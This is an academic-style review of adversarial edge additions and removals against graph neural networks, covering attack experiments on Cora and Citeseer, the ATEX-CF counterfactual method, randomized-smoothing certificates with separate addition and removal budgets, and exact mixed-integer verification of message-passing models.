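Real features are finite, and in Cora they are only zeros and ones. The definition also leaves out removals, since removing some finite inputs always leaves a finite average. It therefore explains why the effect of an addition has no built-in limit, but not how much more harmful a typical addition is than a typical removal.

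### Every single edit tried

To measure the difference, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN, kept its weights fixed and targeted every node in turn. For each target, they added or removed every possible edge to another node, one at a time, and checked whether the target's predicted class changed. Their version of Cora has 2,485 nodes, so this took about 6.2 million trials. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose predicted class changed under at least one of these edits.

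| Graph | One addition | One removal | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.57 | 14.26 | 79.57 |
| Citeseer | 84.66 | 13.77 | 84.66 |

The first and last columns are identical, so every node that some removal flips also flips after some addition. Even nodes with many neighbours of the same class can flip. Adding one edge flipped a Cora node with 12 edges whose entire two-hop neighbourhood shared its class.

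The removal figure for Cora is close to the 12.7% that Dai and colleagues found, and MiBTack's average of 1.3 edits per node is also consistent. Ngo and colleagues measured much lower rates for one edit, but they used a different mix of targets, and their attacks did not try every edge on the victim model.

### Attacks add edges to dissimilar nodes

Attacks that can choose either kind of edit mostly add edges, and they connect the target to nodes with different features and labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, found this pattern in Nettack and several gradient attacks. They measured how similar two papers are by the Jaccard index:

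J(u, v) = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁)

M₁₁ is the number of words that appear in both papers, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ are the numbers of words that appear in only one of them. Two papers with 20 words each that share four words score 4/36, or 0.11. On Cora-ML, a gradient attack gave confidently classified nodes many more neighbours with low scores.

In one example, Nettack attacked a node with three edges. It removed the edge to a neighbour with a score of 0.113 and added edges to two nodes that shared no words with the target. Both the removal and the additions made the neighbourhood less like the target. Nettack could also have changed words but didn't.

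Li and colleagues found that attacks keep choosing the same few partners. They ran three gradient attacks on many targets, with a budget equal to each target's degree. The 50 most popular partners accounted for almost 90% of the added neighbours on Cora and 80% on PubMed. Most partners had at most two edges, although 63% of all PubMed nodes do too. To predict which nodes an attacker will pick, they use the score

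I(v) = ( max over c of sᵥ(c) − sᵥ(y) ) / √dᵥ

where sᵥ(c) is the score that node v's own features give to class c, dᵥ is v's degree and y is the target's class. The best partner has few edges and features that point strongly to another class. Since the target enters the formula only through its class, all targets of one class share the same ranking. An attacker may have 2,805 edges to choose from, but a short list of partners is often enough.

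The pattern depends on homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes with the same label. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (2022), Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues tested DICE, a simple training-time attack that removes edges between nodes with the same label and adds edges between nodes with different labels. In a network of internet companies, where 71% of edges joined companies of the same type, more edits caused more errors. In a university database, where edges join students to courses but never students to students, more edits caused fewer errors, because the new edges fitted the existing structure and made it easier to learn.

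### Where removing edges does more damage

Mara and colleagues mainly studied node embeddings, which are vectors that a method learns for each node from the graph's edges alone. They changed the graph, trained nine embedding methods on it and then trained a classifier on the vectors. When they changed Citeseer at random, adding edges did more damage than removing them up to a budget of about 20% of the edges, and removing them did more damage beyond that.

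The reason is that large removals leave many nodes without edges, while large additions keep every real edge in place. Removing 90% of Citeseer's 3,668 edges leaves 367, so at least 1,376 of its 2,110 nodes have no edges, and these methods have no features to use instead. After adding 90%, real edges still make up 53% of the total. The 20% threshold doesn't apply to an attack on one node, since a single change already affects a quarter of a four-edge neighbourhood.

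Whether adding or removing edges does more harm also depends on the task. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, attacked DeepWalk by changing the graph before training. On PolBlogs, adding about 1,000 edges, equal to 6% of those in the graph, cut node classification performance by more than 23%, and removing edges did less harm. When they attacked link prediction on Cora, removing edges did more harm than adding them. Link prediction uses existing edges to infer which nodes belong together, so each removal takes away some of the evidence.

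| Study | What the model predicts | Edges changed | Timing | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One node's label (GCN) | One at the target | After training | Adding |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | Node labels (DeepWalk, PolBlogs) | 6% of the graph | Before training | Adding |
| Mara and colleagues | Node labels (nine embedding methods) | 10% to 90% of the graph | Before training | Adding up to about 20%, then removing |
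| Mara and colleagues | Existing links (same methods) | 20% of the graph | Before training | Removing, marginally |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | Links (DeepWalk, Cora) | About 12.5% of the graph | Before training | Removing |

Additions also did more harm than removals in some of the training-time tests, so timing alone doesn't explain the disagreement. None of these studies compared the same edits before and after training, so they don't show whether timing explains part of it.

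Some experiments also limited the effect of removals by restricting which edges an attack could remove. Bojchevski and Günnemann always left each node at least one edge, and Mara and colleagues barred most of the removal attacks they tested from splitting the graph into separate parts. Random attacks lowered the average classification score to 0.651 with that restriction and to 0.612 without it.

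Rewiring did more damage to node classification than only adding or only removing edges. But random rewiring makes twice as many changes, because it removes one edge and adds another for each unit of budget. DICE is a fairer test because each of its changes is either an addition or a removal, and it also did more damage than its additions or removals alone.

### ATEX-CF: attacks as explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have altered a prediction. Most explanation methods for GNNs look for edges to remove, whereas most attacks add edges. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, since test-time attacks and counterfactual explanations both consist of a few edits that change the label a fixed model predicts.

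They give the example of a lender that approves people with an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her loan application. Adding one connection would get her approved, but removing connections can't. An approved applicant with four connections would lose approval after one removal, but can't lose it through an addition.

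ATEX-CF searches for edits in five steps:

1. List the existing edges near the target as possible removals.
2. Run GOttack, an attack that picks new neighbours by their position in the surrounding graph structure, to get a list of possible additions.
3. Give each candidate a value between −1 and 1. A value above 0.5 adds the edge and one below −0.5 removes it, and only the largest values within the budget take effect.
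4. Adjust the values by gradient descent. The loss penalises an unchanged label, the number of edits, and large changes in node degrees or local clustering.
5. Drop the least important edits one at a time, as long as the label stays flipped.

The degree penalty is the change in a node's degree divided by its old degree plus one. Adding an edge gives a penalty of 0.5 at a node with one edge but only 0.1 at a node with nine. The penalty therefore makes an attack less likely to connect the target to low-degree nodes, which ordinary attacks tend to choose.

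Zhang and colleagues also propose that the edges a successful attack adds will resemble the counterfactual explanation for the clean graph. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared GOttack's edges with ordinary explanations (the edges that support a prediction) of the attacked graph. On a similarity scale based on graph embeddings, successful attacks scored 0.80 and failed ones 0.39. But an explanation of the attacked graph can include the edges the attack added, which may account for some of the similarity.

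### When removals fail and additions succeed

The theoretical case for additions is clearer. Zhang and colleagues use a simplified model in which the target's score for its current class y is

s = b + Σᵤ wᵤrᵤ

The model predicts class y if the score s is above zero. The score is the sum of b, which comes from the target's own features, and the contributions rᵤ of the target's neighbours, each multiplied by a non-negative weight wᵤ. All current neighbours are assumed to belong to class y, so none of their contributions rᵤ is negative.

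Removals that leave at least one neighbour can't flip the label if

b + min over u of wᵤrᵤ > 0

because even the weakest neighbour keeps the score above zero on its own. Now suppose that each new edge to a node of another class lowers the score by at least γ. Then ⌈s/γ⌉ additions, meaning s/γ rounded up, are enough to flip the label, provided there are that many such nodes. If this number is smaller than the number of neighbours, additions succeed where the same number of removals must fail.

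For example, let b = −0.2 and let four neighbours contribute 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The score is 1.6. Removing the three strongest neighbours lowers the score to 0.1, so the label does not change. If each new edge lowers the score by 0.7, three additions bring it to −0.5 and flip the label. Removing all four neighbours would also flip the label, with a score of −0.2, but the result covers only removals that leave at least one neighbour.

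The assumptions favour additions. Real nodes often have some neighbours from other classes, so losing one or two supportive neighbours may be enough to change the prediction. In a GCN, removing edges also gives the target's own features more weight relative to those of its remaining neighbours. The 14% of Cora nodes that Chen and colleagues flipped with one removal either did not meet the condition or had only one edge.

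### What the ATEX-CF experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested ATEX-CF on six graphs with fixed weights and a shared budget of five edits. The table gives the percentage of targets whose predicted class changed on a GCN. The last column shows ATEX-CF's average number of edits when it succeeded.

| Graph | Best removal-only method | Nettack | ATEX-CF | Added, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 49 | 53 | 72 | 0.90, 0.73 |
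| arXiv | 64 | 86 | 90 | 0.92, 0.28 |
| Chameleon | 39 | 51 | 84 | 1.16, 0.48 |
| BA-Shapes | 73 | 64 | 83 | 1.21, 0.03 |
| Tree-Cycles | 53 | 58 | 58 | 0.69, 0.60 |
| Loan-Decision | 45 | 34 | 68 | 0.38, 0.89 |

The last three graphs are synthetic. On BA-Shapes and Loan-Decision, the best removal-only method beat Nettack, which could both add and remove edges. But ATEX-CF flipped even more targets on BA-Shapes using almost only additions, so the result doesn't show that additions are weak there. On Tree-Cycles, an explanation method flipped 74% of the targets, more than ATEX-CF, with an average of 2.96 removals and 0.13 additions.

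Nettack used all five edits on every target. On Cora it averaged 3.86 additions and 1.14 removals per target. A Cora node with four edges has 2,707 possible edits, and only four of them are removals, so Nettack removed edges far more often than random selection would.

Which method did better also depended on the model. On Loan-Decision, the best removal-only method beat Nettack 39% to 32% on a graph transformer but lost 12% to 41% on a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The second result may reflect a poor search for edges to remove, since Zhang and colleagues show that attention can shrink the gradients that one of the removal-only methods relies on.

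ATEX-CF has high plausibility scores (on Cora, for example, 0.75 compared with 0.13 for Nettack). These are weaker evidence than its success rate because the score uses the same degree and clustering penalties that ATEX-CF minimises during its search.

A further experiment, on Cora, isolates the value of additions more cleanly because it varies only how much of the attack budget each addition uses. The budget was 20 units, and each removal used 1 unit while each addition used C units.

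| Cost of an addition | What the attacker can do | Targets flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up to 40 additions, or a mixture | 70% |
| 15 | One addition and up to five removals, or up to 20 removals | 69% |
| 20 | One addition or up to 20 removals, but not both | 54% |
| 21 | Up to 20 removals | 42% |

Allowing a single addition alongside a few removals raised the success rate from 42% to 69%, but reducing the penalty on further additions hardly helped. The search probably missed some useful edges, since Chen and colleagues flipped about 80% of Cora nodes with one addition. In a separate test with a budget of five, ATEX-CF flipped 69% of the targets when the candidate additions came from GOttack, but only 46% when they were drawn at random.

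### Which budget rule the findings support

A shared budget implies that adding and removing edges are equally difficult for the attacker, but not that they are equally damaging. The limit on each should therefore depend on how difficult that change is for the attacker in practice and what the attacker is permitted to do. The evidence on damage shows how much conclusions about robustness can change with the budget rule.

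There is little support for treating removal-only attacks as the worst case for node classification. About 86% of Cora nodes withstand any single edge removal at the target, but only 20% withstand any single addition. Limiting the attacker to removals makes sense when the attacker can't add edges. The link-prediction results show that removals deserve attention, but they concern a different task.

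In the enumeration on Cora and Citeseer, allowing edge removals as well as additions flipped no extra nodes, which is consistent with an addition-only rule. That result covers only single-edge changes on two homophilic graphs. The loan example is an exception, because an attacker who wants an approved applicant rejected has to remove edges.

The results for DICE and ATEX-CF support letting an attacker both add and remove edges, as a shared budget does. But with a shared budget of one edit, the single figure for Cora is 79.57%, which does not show that removals alone reach only 14.26%.

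Separate budgets for additions and removals distinguish the effect of adding one edge, with limits (1, 0), from that of removing one, with limits (0, 1). Using a shared budget that counts one addition as a fixed number of removals, such as five, would be a poor substitute, because in tests by Mara and colleagues the more harmful operation changed as the budget grew. With larger budgets, the result under a shared budget also doesn't show by itself which combinations of additions and removals did the damage.

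## A certificate with separate limits on added and removed edges

A certificate with separate budgets proves that a node keeps its label in every graph in B(a, d), the set of graphs with at most a added edges and d removed edges. Bojchevski and colleagues use sparsity-aware randomized smoothing to avoid searching this set. The method replaces a classifier's single prediction with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph. If the majority is large enough, a few edits provably can't change the outcome.

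### A vote over noisy graphs

The method starts with any trained node classifier f, called the base classifier. Let φ(A) be a noisy copy of the graph A, in which each pair of nodes may randomly gain or lose its edge. The smoothed classifier g runs f on many noisy copies and gives the target the most frequent label:

g(A) = the class y with the largest vote share, Pr[ f(φ(A)) = y ]

A small edit to A has a limited effect on this vote, because many noisy copies of the edited graph could also have come from the original. The proof uses only the vote shares, so it works for any GNN without an analysis of its layers. Bojchevski and colleagues also train the base classifier on noisy graphs, since it has to label such graphs correctly.

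Earlier methods for binary data flipped every entry with the same probability p. In Cora-ML, p = 0.01 would give each node about 28 random neighbours, compared with about six real ones, and remove only 1% of the real edges. A much smaller p would preserve the graph but give almost no guarantee.

Sparsity-aware smoothing therefore deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and connects each unconnected pair of nodes with a separate probability p₊. With p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0.001, the average Cora-ML node keeps 1.1 of its 5.7 edges and gains 2.8 random ones, so most of its neighbours are random even though p₊ is small.

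### From vote shares to a guarantee

Suppose an attacker makes exactly a additions and d removals, turning A into A′. The noise treats every other pair of nodes the same way in both graphs, so only the a + d edited pairs matter. For a noisy graph G, let q be the number of edited pairs on which G differs from A. Then

Pr[φ(A) = G] / Pr[φ(A′) = G] = ( p₊ / (1 − p₋) )^(q − d) · ( p₋ / (1 − p₊) )^(q − a)

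This likelihood ratio depends on G only through q, so all noisy graphs fall into a + d + 1 regions of constant ratio, one for each value of q from 0 to a + d. The number of regions doesn't depend on the size of the graph, whereas an earlier method needed up to about N⁴ regions for a graph with N nodes. On a set of images, the two methods gave the same guarantees, but the new calculation took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days.

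The vote on the clean graph gives the top class's share p but not which noisy graphs its votes come from. The certificate assumes the worst case, in which they come from the graphs whose probability falls most after the attack. It takes regions in order of their likelihood ratio, highest first, until their probabilities under A add up to p, using only part of the last region if necessary. The total probability of the same portions under A′ is the lowest share the top class can have after the attack. If this exceeds one half, the label can't change.

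For one added edge, there are two regions. With p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0.001, their probabilities are as follows.

| Noisy graphs | From the clean graph | From the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new edge | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| With the new edge | 0.001 | 0.2 |

If the top class has 99% of the votes, in the worst case all those votes come from graphs without the new edge. The attack then reduces their share to 0.99 × 0.8 / 0.999 = 0.79, which is still a majority, so one addition can't flip the label. Three additions leave at least 0.51, but four could leave only 0.41, so the certificate covers three. The attacker does best by using its whole budget, so a proof for exactly a additions and d removals also covers every smaller edit.

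### A worked certificate

The calculation is simpler if the noise only deletes edges, for example with p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 0.9. Suppose there are two classes and the top class gets 99% of the votes. A noisy copy of the clean graph can't contain an edge that the attacker adds, and a noisy copy of the attacked graph can't contain an edge that the attacker removes.

| Noisy graphs that contain | From the clean graph | From the attacked graph |
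|---|---|---|
| At least one edge the attacker removes | 1 − 0.9^d | 0 |
| None of the edited edges | 0.9^d | 0.9^a |
| At least one edge the attacker adds | 0 | 1 − 0.9^a |

In the worst case, the top class wins every vote in the first row, and all of these votes disappear after the attack. Its other votes, 0.99 − (1 − 0.9^d) = 0.9^d − 0.01, come from the second row. They make up a fraction 1 − 0.01/0.9^d of that row, which has probability 0.9^a after the attack. The top class may lose every vote in the third row, so

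vote share after the attack ≥ 0.9^a · (1 − 0.01 / 0.9^d)

This value stays above one half for 6 additions alone (0.526), 37 removals alone (0.507), and 5 additions combined with 25 removals (0.508). The table gives the largest number of removals the certificate covers for each number of additions.

| Additions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 37 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 25 | 16 |

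The certificate doesn't cover seven added edges, even if none are removed. A shared budget has to allow for an attacker who only adds edges, so the same vote certifies a shared budget of only six changes. That limit doesn't show that the node can withstand 37 removals.

### Why additions are harder to certify

Each added edge survives the noise in 10% of the copies. The noise could never produce those copies from the clean graph, so the clean vote gives no information about how the model labels them, and the certificate has to count them all as votes against the predicted class. Every addition therefore multiplies the guaranteed share of the vote by 0.9, so even a unanimous vote certifies only six additions.

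After a removal, every noisy copy of the attacked graph could also have come from the clean graph, so the clean vote already includes the model's labels for these copies. However, the 1% of votes for other classes could be concentrated among them. The more edges the attacker removes, the smaller the share of the clean vote these copies make up, and the larger the fraction of them that could have dissenting labels. Raising the top class's share from 99% to 99.9% leaves fewer dissenting votes, so the certificate covers 58 removals instead of 37, but still only six additions.

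Raising p₋ to 0.95 would extend the certificate to 13 additions. But the noise would then delete every edge of a six-edge node in 74% of copies, up from 53% at p₋ = 0.9. The base classifier would often have to label the node from its own features alone, so part of the extra robustness would come from using the graph less.

Random additions help too, because a noisy copy that contains the attacker's edge could then have come from the clean graph. With p₋ = 0.8 and 99% of the votes going to the top class, raising p₊ from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the number of certified additions from three to seven. However, it also gives each node in Cora-ML about 28 random neighbours. Because the graph is sparse, these obscure the real edges and make it hard for the top class to keep 99% of the votes.

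### Results on citation networks

On Cora-ML and PubMed, Bojchevski and colleagues tested a GCN, a graph attention network and APPNP, which spreads predictions by personalised PageRank. They give average certified limits, or radii, only for changes to node features, which add or remove words recorded for a paper. The table shows these radii for the GCN.

| Noise | Removed words | Added words |
|---|---|---|
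| p₋ = p₊ = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Every setting with two different probabilities gives larger radii than the single probability, although the gain for added words is slight when p₊ = 0. The edge results are plotted without exact figures, but Bojchevski and colleagues report an even larger advantage over a single probability. They found edges harder to certify than features, and edge additions the hardest of all. APPNP was the most robust of the three models to edge changes, while the graph attention network was the most robust to feature changes. They conclude that none of the models is really robust, especially to edge changes.

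They attribute the difficulty with additions to the low degree of most nodes, since an attacker can easily change such a node's predicted class by linking it to a few nodes from another class. The attack experiments support this, but the certified radii are weak evidence for it. The calculation uses only the vote shares and the noise probabilities, so any two-class classifier that gives 99% of its votes to one class gets a certificate for 3 additions or 17 removals when p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0.001. The gap would be the same even if additions and removals affected the classifier equally. In the row of the table where the two noise probabilities are equal, the radii are also equal.

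A certificate for removals can still be useful against an attacker who adds edges. Suppose the attacker has added 20 edges before the defender sees the graph. The original graph is then 20 removals away from the observed one. If the certificate for the observed graph covers 20 removals, the model gives both graphs the same label. Bojchevski and colleagues use this argument to justify noise that only deletes edges, which considerably improved the certified ratio for removals. But the defender can check this only after the attack, so there is no guarantee in advance that 20 additions will fail. If they succeed, the defender gets no such certificate.

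### What the guarantee applies to

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and does not cover the base GCN when it is run directly. It ensures that a node's label stays the same, but that label may be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose label is both correct and certified.

Bojchevski and colleagues estimate the vote shares from a million noisy graphs and replace the observed share with a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence. If the top class wins 990,000 of the million votes, the bound is about 0.9898, and the certificate in the worked example falls from 37 removals to 36. The loss is greater with fewer samples. Under the same noise, a unanimous vote would certify 110 removals with a million samples but only 44 with a thousand. The 1% risk of error applies to each node separately, so among 1,000 nodes certified this way, up to ten certificates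 could be wrong on average.

Certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, most of it spent on sampling.

A node without a certificate may still be robust, because the bound assumes a classifier chosen to lose as many votes as possible, and a trained GNN may behave much better. The method also doesn't use homophily or how neighbouring nodes' predictions are often related. Bojchevski and colleagues suggest using both to strengthen it.

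### When additions and removals have different costs

An attacker may find one kind of edit harder than the other without having a fixed limit on each. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, give each addition a cost c₊ and each removal a cost c₋, and allow any edit with

c₊ · add(A′) + c₋ · rem(A′) ≤ ε

Earlier deterministic certificates could only count a type of change with a weight of one or ban it with a weight of infinity. One of the generalised procedures, for classifying whole graphs, loops over every number of additions i up to ε/c₊ and, for each i, every number of removals j up to (ε − c₊i)/c₋. It needs both numbers because the model averages over neighbours, and the edits change a node's degree by i − j. The procedure finds the worst result for each pair at each node, then combines the nodes under the global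 budget.

The same idea turns a table of certified pairs into a certificate with costs. Suppose an addition costs 5, a removal costs 1, and the budget is 34. The attacker's largest affordable pairs, written as (additions, removals), are

(0, 34), (1, 29), (2, 24), (3, 19), (4, 14), (5, 9) and (6, 4)

All seven lie within the limits of the worked certificate, so the node is robust. A budget of 35 also allows seven additions, which the certificate doesn't cover. If removals instead cost 5 and additions cost 1, the certified budget is only 6, the same as when both cost 1. Raising the cost of removals doesn't help, because the limit comes from an attacker who makes only additions.

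Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann found the same pattern for a smoothed two-layer GCN on Cora-ML with p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0.001. Counting each added edge more heavily against the budget greatly increased the provable robustness at a given budget, while counting removals more heavily had almost no effect. They take this as a sign that additions are much better at changing predictions. But the worked certificate produces the same pattern without any information about how the model responds to particular edges, so the noise settings could explain much of it.

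### One attacker and many targets

Separate certificates for many nodes can overstate the damage that one attack could do across the whole graph. Each certificate assumes that the attacker uses its entire budget against that node, but an attacker who has to produce a single edited graph has one budget for all the nodes. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) instead counts the predictions guaranteed to survive the same attack.

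Their method uses the limited reach of a GNN. With two layers, a removal counts against a node's certificate only if it falls within the node's two-hop neighbourhood. Let pₙ be the smallest number of removals that node n's own certificate doesn't cover, and let tₙ = 1 if the attack goes beyond that certificate. For a set T of targets and a budget of D removals, the guaranteed number of unchanged predictions is

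minimum over all allocations of the removals: |T| − Σ tₙ

where tₙ can be 1 only if at least pₙ removals fall in n's neighbourhood, and the total is at most D

Suppose 100 nodes have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, each node is certified against four edge removals, and the attacker can remove 50 edges. No single node is certified against 50 removals, but at least 90 nodes must keep their labels, because the attacker needs five removals in a node's neighbourhood to exceed its certified limit and can do this for at most ten nodes. Real neighbourhoods overlap, so one removal can count towards the limits of several nodes, and finding the attacker's best allocation requires an optimisation program.

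If the attacker can make several types of change, each node has a list of the smallest combinations that its certificate doesn't cover. In the worked certificate, this list includes (7, 0), (6, 17) and (5, 26). An attack falls outside the certificate only if it matches or exceeds some combination on the list in every component.

To save time, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues let the program split edits into fractions. This gives the attacker extra freedom, so the resulting count of certified nodes may be too low but never too high. On Citeseer, the collective certificate increased the average certified radius from 7.18 to 351.73 for removing words from node features, not for changing edges. The average is taken over budgets, each weighted by the share of nodes certified, so it doesn't mean that a typical node can withstand 351 changes aimed at it alone.

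The program can also include local limits that the single-node certificates lack. On Cora-ML with a global budget of 1,000 edge removals, allowing at most one removal per node more than doubled the share of certified nodes. When the number of nodes under the attacker's control was also fixed, increasing the global budget eventually stopped changing that share.

The method does not work for edge additions, because an attacker who can add edges can bring any node within two hops of any other, so every edit might affect every prediction. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues therefore exclude edge additions, which they describe as less relevant in practice, but Bojchevski and colleagues argue that in many applications adding edges is more feasible than removing them. The collective certificate also does little for a defender concerned with a single node, because the attacker can use its whole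 budget in that node's neighbourhood.

### Separate and shared limits in later certificates

AuditVotes, a 2025 framework by Lai and colleagues, keeps separate limits on added and removed edges and tries to make the noise less damaging. Before the base classifier labels a noisy graph, a repair step removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adds edges between similar ones. The original proof still applies because the repair step and the classifier together form another base classifier. The repair uses only node features, which an edge attacker can't change.

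AuditVotes also discards votes in which the classifier has low confidence. This requires a new proof, because an attack can change which votes are kept as well as how they are distributed among the classes. Lai and colleagues prove a certificate that holds for any filter that depends only on the noisy graph.

In their Citeseer results, noise strong enough to certify up to 20 added edges reduced the clean accuracy of ordinary smoothing to 14.7%, about the same as random guessing among six classes. Its certified accuracy was also 14.7%, so the certificate covered essentially every correct prediction. A classifier that always gave the same label would show the same pattern, since no edit could change its output. A learned repair step raised clean accuracy to 70.9%, and adding the vote filter gave a certified accuracy of 72.6%. The running time increased by less than 1%.

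Other certificates set a single limit on added and removed edges combined. GNNCert and AGNNCert, as Lai and colleagues describe them, use a fixed rule based on node IDs to divide the edges into groups. The base classifier then votes once on each group's subgraph. An added or removed edge belongs to exactly one group, so it can change at most one vote. If one class leads another by 45 votes to 15 across 60 subgraphs, 14 changes can reduce the lead only to 31–29, whether they are additions, removals or a mixture. These certificates don't use sampling, so they don't carry its 1% risk of error.

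The resulting certificate covers 14 additions, compared with six in the worked example, but only 14 removals instead of 37. It reduces accuracy by a similar amount. With 60 groups, each subgraph contains about 133 of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges, so most nodes have no edges in a given subgraph. Adding the AuditVotes repair step to GNNCert on Cora-ML improved clean accuracy by 12.7% and certified accuracy by 13.9%.

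RobLight, an exact verifier from *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025), handles both additions and removals, but its budgets limit total changes (global) and changes at each node (local). A budget of (5, 2) in its tests allows five changes in total and at most two at any node, so it can't be compared directly with a certificate for five additions and two removals. RobLight also checks the original GNN instead of a smoothed version, so its proofs don't depend on noise or votes.

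## Exact verification: checking every allowed edit to a node's neighbourhood

An exact verifier uses the weights of the trained GNN, which a smoothing certificate does not. Given enough time, it either proves that no allowed edit changes the target's label or finds an edit that does. So far, exact verifiers can handle only small models, and researchers have tested them on node classification mostly with edge removals.

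### The fragile set and the budgets

The question that these verifiers answer comes from Bojchevski and Günnemann, who set it out in 2019. It starts from a trained model, a target node, a global budget D, a local budget bᵥ for each node v, and a fragile set F, which lists the node pairs whose edges the attacker controls. If E is the set of edges in the clean graph, the attacker can produce any edge set E′ that satisfies

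E \ F ⊆ E′ ⊆ E ∪ F, with at most D changes in total and at most bᵥ changes at each node v

Under the first condition, the attacker can't change any pair outside F. If F = E, the attacker can remove any edge but can't add one. If F contains only unconnected pairs, the attacker can only add edges. Without budgets, a fragile set of 20 pairs allows 2²⁰ graphs, or about a million. The verifier has to decide whether the target's label changes in any of the allowed graphs.

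Zügner and Günnemann had already combined local and global budgets in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), but for changes to node features rather than edges.

### An exact method for PageRank models

Bojchevski and Günnemann answered the question for models that average scores over all nodes, using personalised PageRank as the weights. Let rᵢ be the amount by which a rival class outscores the correct class at node i before any averaging. The attacker wants the random walker to spend its time at nodes where rᵢ is high. The algorithm gives each node a value

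xᵢ = rᵢ + α · (mean of xⱼ over the nodes j that i links to)

where α is the probability that the walker follows an edge instead of restarting. Adding an edge from i to j helps the attacker if xⱼ is above the current mean at i, and removing one helps if xⱼ is below it. The algorithm makes up to bᵢ of the most helpful flips at every node, recomputes the values, and repeats until the choice of flips stops changing.

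With local budgets alone, this finds the worst allowed graph in polynomial time, because a flip at one node doesn't use up another node's budget. For a given pair of classes, the best flips are also the same for every target, so one run per pair is enough to check every node in the graph. Cora has seven classes, so it needs at most 49 runs.

Under a global budget, each flip used at one node leaves fewer for the others, and the problem becomes NP-hard. For this case, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute only a lower bound on the worst-case margin. A positive bound proves that the node is robust, but a negative one doesn't show whether it is. The method also doesn't apply to message-passing GNNs.

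### Turning a network into constraints

In *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present SCIP-MPNN, a verifier that translates a message-passing GNN into a mixed-integer program. Such a program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers exist for it. Liu and colleagues take a similar approach in GNNev, which also covers models that aggregate by maximum or mean.

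Both verifiers treat GraphSAGE models, in which each layer computes

hᵥ ← ReLU( W₁hᵥ + W₂ · aggregate(hᵤ for every edge from u to v) + b )

GNNev's last layer has no ReLU. In node classification, edges are directed, and a node receives messages only along its incoming edges.

GNNev gives each fragile pair (u, v) a variable pᵤᵥ, which is 1 if the attacker changes that pair and 0 otherwise. The budgets then become simple sums:

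Σ pᵤᵥ ≤ D over all fragile pairs, and Σ pᵤᵥ ≤ bᵥ over the fragile pairs that point to v

Let eᵤᵥ be 1 if the edited graph has an edge from u to v. It equals pᵤᵥ for a pair that was unconnected and 1 − pᵤᵥ for an existing edge. Node u then contributes aᵤᵥ = eᵤᵥhᵤ to the message at v. This product of two unknowns isn't linear, so SCIP-MPNN replaces it with inequalities. If hᵤ is known to lie between lo and hi, they are

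lo · e ≤ a ≤ hi · e

h − hi · (1 − e) ≤ a ≤ h − lo · (1 − e)

When e is 0, the first line forces a to be 0. When e is 1, the second line forces a to equal h.

The remaining constraints describe the aggregation, the weights and the ReLU steps. A final constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted class at the target. If the solver proves that no values satisfy all the constraints, the node is robust. If it finds values that do, the variables pᵤᵥ show which edges to change.

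### Bounds on a sum, a maximum and a mean

Solvers usually begin by letting e take fractional values, and a wider range from lo to hi then makes the inequalities much looser. Suppose e = 0.5 and h = 1, so the contribution should be 0.5. With a range from 0 to 2, the inequalities allow any contribution from 0 to 1. With a range from −9 to 9, they allow anything from −3.5 to 4.5, and the solver must explore many more cases to rule out an attack.

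The simplest way to compute ranges ignores the budget and treats every possible neighbour as optional. Hojny and colleagues instead start from the node's existing neighbours and make only as many harmful changes as the budget allows. In their six-node example with a budget of three changes, this narrows one range from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9]. A more aggressive version recomputes the ranges during the search, using the edges the solver has already fixed.

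Liu and colleagues also derive ranges for the maximum and the mean. In their example, a node has one fixed neighbour, two neighbours the attacker can remove and two the attacker can add, with a budget of one change.

| Neighbour | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 1 |
| Removable, first | 2 | 3 |
| Removable, second | 3 | 5 |
| Addable, first | −3 | 4 |
| Addable, second | −2 | 2 |

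For a sum, each change has a separate effect, so the verifier can rank the changes and take the worst. The three existing neighbours add up to at least 5. Removing the second removable neighbour or adding the first addable one lowers this minimum to 2. The highest possible sum is 9 + 4 = 13.

The maximum can't exceed 5. It also can't fall below 2, because the attacker can remove only one of the two removable neighbours, and the other still has a value of at least 2.

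Ranking single changes doesn't work for mean aggregation, because each change also alters the number of neighbours to divide by. GNNev therefore considers each split of the shared budget into exact numbers of removals and additions. Each split fixes the divisor, so GNNev can rank the changes within it.

| Removals | Additions | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 1.67 | (1 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 3 |
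| 1 | 0 | (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 | (1 + 5) / 2 = 3 |
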